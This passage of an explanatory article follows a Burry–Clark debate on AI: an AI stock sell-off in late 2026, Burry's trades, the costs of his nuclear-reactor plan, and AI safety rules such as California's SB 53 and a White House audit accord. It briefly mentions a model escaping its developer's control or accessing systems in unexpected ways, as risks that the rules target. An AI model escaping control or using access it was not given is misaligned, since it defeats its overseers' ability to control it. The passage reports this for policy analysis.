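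But the owners could also invest the money, companies could lower prices, the central bank could cut interest rates, and the government could tax the profits and pay benefits. Citrini and Shah's scenario requires all of these responses to be too slow or too small. It takes little more than two years, so Congress would have to act very quickly to respond in time.

Britain's Industrial Revolution falls between the two positions. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Demand didn't collapse, because factory owners invested much of their profit in more factories. The economy survived easily, but a generation of workers got little of the benefit. Economists call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the conditions of English workers in the 1840s.

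Modern growth could be much faster. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's research institute, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% while the economy grows 15% a year. Total pay would return to its old level in just over two years, because 45% of an economy a third larger equals 60% of the original, but people who had lost their jobs wouldn't necessarily receive any of it.

It was odd for Burry to share the essay, because he had said in January that he would be shocked if AI agents displaced millions of workers. He may have found it interesting. The two dangers can also overlap, since AI could ruin software companies and their lenders without earning enough to pay for its data centers.

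By December 2026 very little of the scenario had happened. Unemployment was 4.0%, compared with 10.2% in the essay. The essay placed the stock market's peak in October 2026, when the S&P 500 set its record, but this looks like a coincidence because the fall that followed began with doubts about whether AI companies would earn enough, not with mass unemployment.

### The sell-off of November 2026

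Nvidia's shares were already falling before Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026). At first the trouble seemed mostly limited to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reported that its shares lost 12.75% in the five trading days to November 13, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose.

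On November 17 Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had doubled, but its shares kept falling, and by the end of the week the losses had spread. On November 20 Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was examining its accounting. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had lost more than 40% since their October peak. Three other big chip companies fell more than 10% that day. Japan's and South Korea's main indexes had each lost more than 5% overnight, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026).

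The S&P 500 was now more than 10% below its record, which investors call a correction. Rennison (2026), in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*, traced the fall to several worries that had built up over weeks:

- Future profits might not justify how much AI companies were borrowing and spending.
- The midterm elections had made new obstacles to data center construction more likely.
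- Shortages of parts could slow some companies' growth.
- Nvidia's leadership was in crisis.

Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that week, and they fell 9.1% on their second day of trading.

Then, on Monday, November 23, Nvidia gave Huang his job back, and its shares rose 31%. The figures for November 19 and 20 in this table follow from the later prices and the reported daily changes:

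| Date | Nvidia share | S&P 500 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | about $146 | 7,176 | Day before the worst of the sell-off |
| November 20 | about $125.50 | 6,910 | Reports of the accounting inquiry |
| November 23 | $164.50 | 7,253 | Huang returns |
| December 4 | about $139 | 7,297 | Nvidia delays its quarterly report |

The relief didn't last for Nvidia, which on December 4 missed the deadline for its quarterly report for the first time since 2006. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), the company cited a "material weakness" in its internal controls, partly because senior managers hadn't disclosed relationships as company policy requires, and its shares fell 7.8%. They ended the day at least a third below their October peak. The S&P 500 was at least 5% below its own peak, and the Nasdaq was still up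 for the year.

Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years on the same day. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal targets for fourth-quarter revenue. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, so it depends on OpenAI being able to pay.

### What a fall in shares can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, how sure they are and what they could earn elsewhere. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today to an investor who wants a return of 4% a year, and about $61 to one who wants 5%. A one-point rise in interest rates can cut the value of that profit by 9% even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In November 2026 the American government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds, which gave investors a safe alternative to shares.

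Nvidia's 31% jump shows that a single price move may be weak evidence about the technology. The company's value rose by almost a trillion dollars in a day, though it had the same chips, customers and contracts on Monday as on Friday. Investors may have been right that Huang matters a great deal to Nvidia, or they may have panicked on Friday. Either way, they had learned nothing new about whether data centers will pay for themselves.

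Oracle's fall is better evidence for Burry because it followed news about revenue. He worries that if customers don't pay an AI lab enough, the lab won't be able to meet its commitments to a company that borrowed to build for it. But although OpenAI had missed its own targets, which may have been very ambitious, it hadn't failed to pay Oracle.

Falling share prices can cause trouble as well as reflect it. When their shares are low, CoreWeave and other companies that need new money have to give up more of the business to raise it, and lenders become more careful. A long slump in AI shares could therefore end the AI buildout even if demand for AI stayed strong. Burry predicted roughly this order, with shares falling first and spending later.

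The November sell-off was too short to test whether the wider economy can cope. American consumers became more confident in November and in early December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that manufacturing had grown for the eleventh month in a row and that job openings in October were at their highest since May 2024. But most of these figures come from before or during the sell-off, and households usually take months to adjust their spending. Investors still seemed to expect shoppers to keep spending on November 20, when they bid up Walmart and the makers of everyday goods while selling technology stocks.

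### Burry's trades after the debate

Burry's positions are hard to follow because he no longer runs a fund for outside investors. According to the investment platform INDmoney, his last official filing covered September 2025. Since then, the public has seen only the trades he chooses to describe. He can't easily hide a position he has already announced, but nobody else can work out his overall gains or losses.

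Burry revealed a bet against Oracle at about the time the debate came out, according to headlines collected in Fortune's *Michael Burry*. That looks like one of his better calls, although whether he made money depends on what he paid and when he sold. In March he told subscribers in *Foundations* (Burry, 2026) that he had been attacking the AI story but had "yet to tackle directly the overvaluation of the market itself". By July he was also betting against Caterpillar, whose shares had risen 172% on AI-related demand.

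Burry also changed his mind about timing. Live Terminal's *Michael Burry pulls back on risk* reports that he closed put options on Nvidia and Palantir expiring in December 2026 and didn't replace them. He was "happy to sit on cash", but kept other puts, on Palantir and a Nasdaq fund, that ran into 2027. A put becomes worthless if the fall comes after it expires, so an investor who is right about a bubble can still lose everything he paid for the option.

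When Huang resigned, Burry urged Nvidia's shareholders to sell. He argued that the company could lose relationships that its AI business depended on (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Michael Burry Says 'Get Out' of Nvidia Stock*). He also thought the financing of the boom was a bigger threat than Huang's departure (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Says Nvidia’s Biggest Problem Isn’t Jensen Huang*). Anyone who sold at the close on November 13 got more than $146 a share, which was still above the December 4 price of about $139.

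Burry had become more cautious by then. *Michael Burry and Elon Musk Disagree on NVIDIA* (Moadel, 2026) quotes his newsletter, where he said that by November 20 he had taken profits on half of his Nvidia puts and half of his puts on a fund of chip companies. He paired the remaining Nvidia puts with call options, which gain value when a share rises. This combination, called a straddle, makes money if the price moves far enough in either direction and loses money if it barely moves.

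The calls would have gained a lot three days later, when Nvidia jumped. Burry had written that "history says there will be big rallies", and he estimated that rallies during the long market declines of the 1930s and 2000s averaged 22%. He still seems to expect a long decline, but no longer a steady one. He kept his April 2027 puts on the Nasdaq 100.

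## What did they ask governments to do?

For the last question of the debate, McKenzie asked the others what worried them most and what they would tell senior policymakers if they had five minutes. Burry, who expects investors to lose much of what they are spending on AI, asked for a trillion dollars of public money for electricity. Clark asked governments to watch AI companies, including his own, more closely. Patel didn't answer.

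### How worried were they?

Burry wrote that today's AI hardly worries him. His one complaint was that chatbots could make people "dumber", such as doctors who rely on them and forget the medicine they learned.

Some evidence supports him. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The tool recognizes images and isn't a chatbot, and other things may have changed at the clinics, but the drop is large.

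Burry was also relaxed about AI far more capable than people. He grew up with nuclear drills at school and helicopters spraying insecticide over his soccer games, and he thinks "humans will adapt". This is a weak argument, because if the Cold War had ended in nuclear war, few people would have survived to draw the opposite lesson. People also adapted to nuclear weapons partly through government action, such as arms treaties and a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

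Clark's main fear was AI that builds better AI. He thought it would make progress much faster and probably harder for people to understand. He also expected it to sharply increase economic activity, so he saw it as both the greatest danger and the greatest opportunity.

### What a trillion dollars would buy

Burry wanted the government to "dot the whole country with small nuclear reactors", overriding protests and regulations, and to build a new national grid. He suggested a federally funded Nuclear Defense Force to guard the reactors. He called the plan the only hope of keeping up with China in power generation and of growing enough to pay off the national debt.

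Small reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts each, roughly a third as much as a large one. Their supporters hope that factories can turn them out cheaply, but no American company has yet shown this, so the best guides to cost are a few real projects:

| Project | Cost per kilowatt | Capacity for $1 trillion | Capacity for $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactors in Utah (canceled in 2023) | $20,000 | 50 GW | 25 GW |
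| Two large reactors at Vogtle, Georgia | $16,000 | 63 GW | 31 GW |
| Four small reactors at Darlington, Ontario | $12,500 | 80 GW | 40 GW |
| Half the Ontario cost (hypothetical) | $6,250 | 160 GW | 80 GW |

The Utah and Ontario figures are estimates made before construction, while Georgia's is roughly what the reactors cost. The last column matters because Burry's trillion dollars also has to pay for the grid. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, estimated in 2017 that replacing the American grid, including power plants, would cost almost $5 trillion.

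Even spending the whole trillion on reactors at Ontario's price would buy only 80 gigawatts, a bit less than the nuclear capacity the United States already has. Running 90% of the time, those reactors would generate about 630 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or roughly 15% of American electricity use. China's electricity use grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, so the plan would match about 15 months of Chinese growth. China also gets much of its new power from solar and wind, which are quicker to build than reactors.

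The reactors' electricity would be expensive, though AI companies could afford it. If the government borrowed at 5% and repaid the loan over 40 years, construction would add about 9 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Fuel and staff might bring the total to 12 cents. The electricity to run an H100 chip would then cost 17 cents an hour, and H100s were renting for more than $2.50 an hour.

So AI companies may not need a subsidy for the electricity itself. The better case for public money is that private companies fear cost overruns and delays during construction. The Vogtle reactors were supposed to cost $14 billion but cost about $35 billion and were seven years late. A government could absorb such overruns on the first few reactors, and later buyers would benefit if costs came down.

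### How long it would take

Ontario's power company started building its first small reactor in May 2025 and expects to finish it in 2030. An American program that began in 2027 would probably not have its first reactors running before 2032. By then, chips from late 2026 would be near the end of their lives even if they lasted six years, so the reactors Burry called for would power later generations of chips.

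Building the rest would take much longer. Reaching 80 gigawatts would require about 267 reactors of 300 megawatts each. France, which ran probably the most successful program of this kind, connected 54 large reactors between 1977 and 1993, or about 3.5 gigawatts a year. At that rate, 80 gigawatts would take 23 years. The American economy is much bigger than France's was, so it could build faster, but France had a single national utility that ordered the same few designs repeatedly.

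Overriding regulations would save some time on permits, but builders would still need trained welders, reactor vessels and fuel. Guarding the reactors could also be costly. The United States has nuclear plants at 54 sites, and the number of guards a reactor needs doesn't fall in proportion to its size.

Reactors have one big advantage over data centers as an investment because they can run for 60 years and supply anybody. If AI disappoints, a factory or a city can use their electricity. Burry can therefore expect the chips to lose money and still want the reactors without contradicting himself.

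### Is electricity the limit?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its yearly outlook in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that data centers could use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under the agency's "stated policies" scenario. Simon Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed but doesn't assume they will keep every pledge.

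AI accounts for much of the growth in electricity demand. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US electricity use will rise by almost 2% a year. Data centers should account for about half of the US increase this decade, according to Semafor's *global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds*. Their share is about 5 gigawatts of extra continuous demand each year. Burry's 80 gigawatts would cover about 15 years of that growth, so the size of his proposal is reasonable, though the timing is poor.

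Companies want to build data centers faster than grids can supply them with power. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites the agency's count of 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At full capacity, they would use 438 TWh a year, equal to most of the increase the agency expects from all the world's data centers by 2030. In some of the main markets, the planned projects would together need more power than current peak demand, according to a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

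But electricity is only one of several shortages. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. A reactor can replace gas turbines, but it still needs transformers and a grid connection, and it doesn't ease the shortages of memory chips or packaging.

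The rising rents for old H100s suggest that chips were at least as scarce as power in the autumn of 2026.

The grid is the stronger part of Burry's proposal, and some grid improvements would be much faster and cheaper than building reactors. In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centers. The agency estimates that better grid equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term.

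Flexible rules help because power companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data center that uses less power in those hours can connect without anyone building a new plant for it. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity over a year. That is nearly as much as the trillion dollars of reactors would provide. The estimate ignores some limits on transmission lines, so the true figure is probably lower, but even half as much new supply would justify so small a cut in use.

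Meanwhile, developers are turning to gas. *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* (Eco-Business) reports that orders for gas turbines for data centers rose 70% in 2025, and that on-site gas plants could supply data centers with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. This is one reason to want reactors anyway. The agency expects data centers' carbon dioxide emissions to rise 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

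### What Washington has done about power

The American government was already doing some of what Burry asked for when he wrote. In May 2025 Trump signed orders meant to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, have ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and make regulators decide on new reactors within 18 months. That October the government announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors. In December it awarded $800 million to two small-reactor projects, in Tennessee and Michigan. In March 2026 regulators let TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded, start building a new type of reactor in Wyoming.

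These sums are far below a trillion dollars. The 2050 target would require about 300 gigawatts of new reactors, which would cost $3.75 trillion at Ontario's cost per gigawatt.

Federal policy on the grid has concentrated on who should pay. A week after the debate, the White House and several governors urged PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to pay for new power plants. In March, Google, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to cover the cost of the power their data centers need. Semafor reports that the administration has also pushed to keep old coal plants open. None of these measures would create the new national grid that Burry and Clark wanted.

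Clark "strongly" agreed with Burry about energy, which he compared to past road building and electrification programs. He also suggested data centers could be test customers for new energy technologies. An AI company can afford expensive power from an unproven reactor more easily than a town can. Clark has an interest here, because his company needs electricity and would rather not pay for the whole grid.

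### Who has to tell the government what?

Clark had two requests of his own. He wanted governments to demand transparency from AI companies "about exactly what they're seeing" of self-improving AI, and to have outside testers whom they trust. Three laws, one of which has yet to take effect, and a voluntary agreement go part of the way:

| Measure | Binding? | What companies disclose | Outside testing |
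|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Safety plans, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Not required |
| European Union's AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Yes | Safety documents, mostly to regulators | Expected in many cases under a voluntary code |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Safety plans, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
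| White House accord, September 2026 | No | A plan and timetable for safety controls | An auditor, chosen by the company |

The California law took effect eight days before the debate came out. Its rule on internal use comes closest to Clark's request, because a lab would see AI improving itself long before selling the result. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and they cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A lab wouldn't have to file a report just because its research had doubled in speed. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

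The law also applies only to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing. Legislators chose this threshold because computing is easy to measure. If labs keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing, as METR thinks Anthropic has, the threshold will become a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

So far the public has learned about self-improving AI mostly from Anthropic's securities filings and METR's assessment of the company. METR's assessment resembles what Clark asked for, but Anthropic took part voluntarily and decided what to remove from the published version.

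### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, signed an agreement with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on December 3, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

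The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Checking this is sensible, but the announced commitments don't mention AI that improves itself.

Clark also wanted testers whom the government trusts, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor and can drop one who finds too much. Burry made his fortune betting against mortgage bonds with a similar conflict of interest, because the sellers paid the agencies that gave the bonds excellent ratings. Licensing auditors, or having the government choose them, would reduce the problem.

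Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Trump has also ordered officials to develop a voluntary process for benchmarking AI models. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* includes commentary describing this as a shift toward caution.

### Anthropic's lobbying

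Clark was Anthropic's head of policy at the time of the debate, so his five-minute pitch overlapped with his job. Anthropic supported the California law before it passed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, responded to one of Clark's essays by accusing the company of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic would find safety rules easier to meet than a new company would, but the California law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which exempts nearly every start-up from them.

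In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's version evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

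The bill is hard to reconcile with what Clark said in January. If anyone can call themselves an evaluator, policymakers have little reason to trust the results. And if Clark is right that self-improving AI would be hard to understand, the government might not be able to prove an imminent danger in time.

### What neither of them asked for

Clark expected AI to spread from programmers to lawyers, scientists and consultants, but he proposed nothing to help people who might lose their jobs. His company, Anthropic, had published a list of possible policies three months earlier, including grants for retraining and taxes on AI use.

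Help for workers could cost much less than reactors. Suppose a million people lose jobs that pay $100,000 and find new ones at $60,000. If the government covered half of the difference for two years, it would spend $20 billion a year, or $40 billion in all, which is 4% of the $1 trillion Burry proposed spending. The United States ran a small program like this for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but Congress let it lapse in 2022.

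It is odder that Burry didn't ask for rules on private credit or accounting, because he had just warned that private credit might "get destroyed" and that companies could hide worthless equipment in their accounts. Regulators could make private funds report how much data center debt they hold and how much they have borrowed from banks to hold it. They could also make companies publish the age of their chips and the value of those still waiting for power. Both rules could take effect well before the first reactor was built, and neither would need new technology or a trillion dollars in spending.
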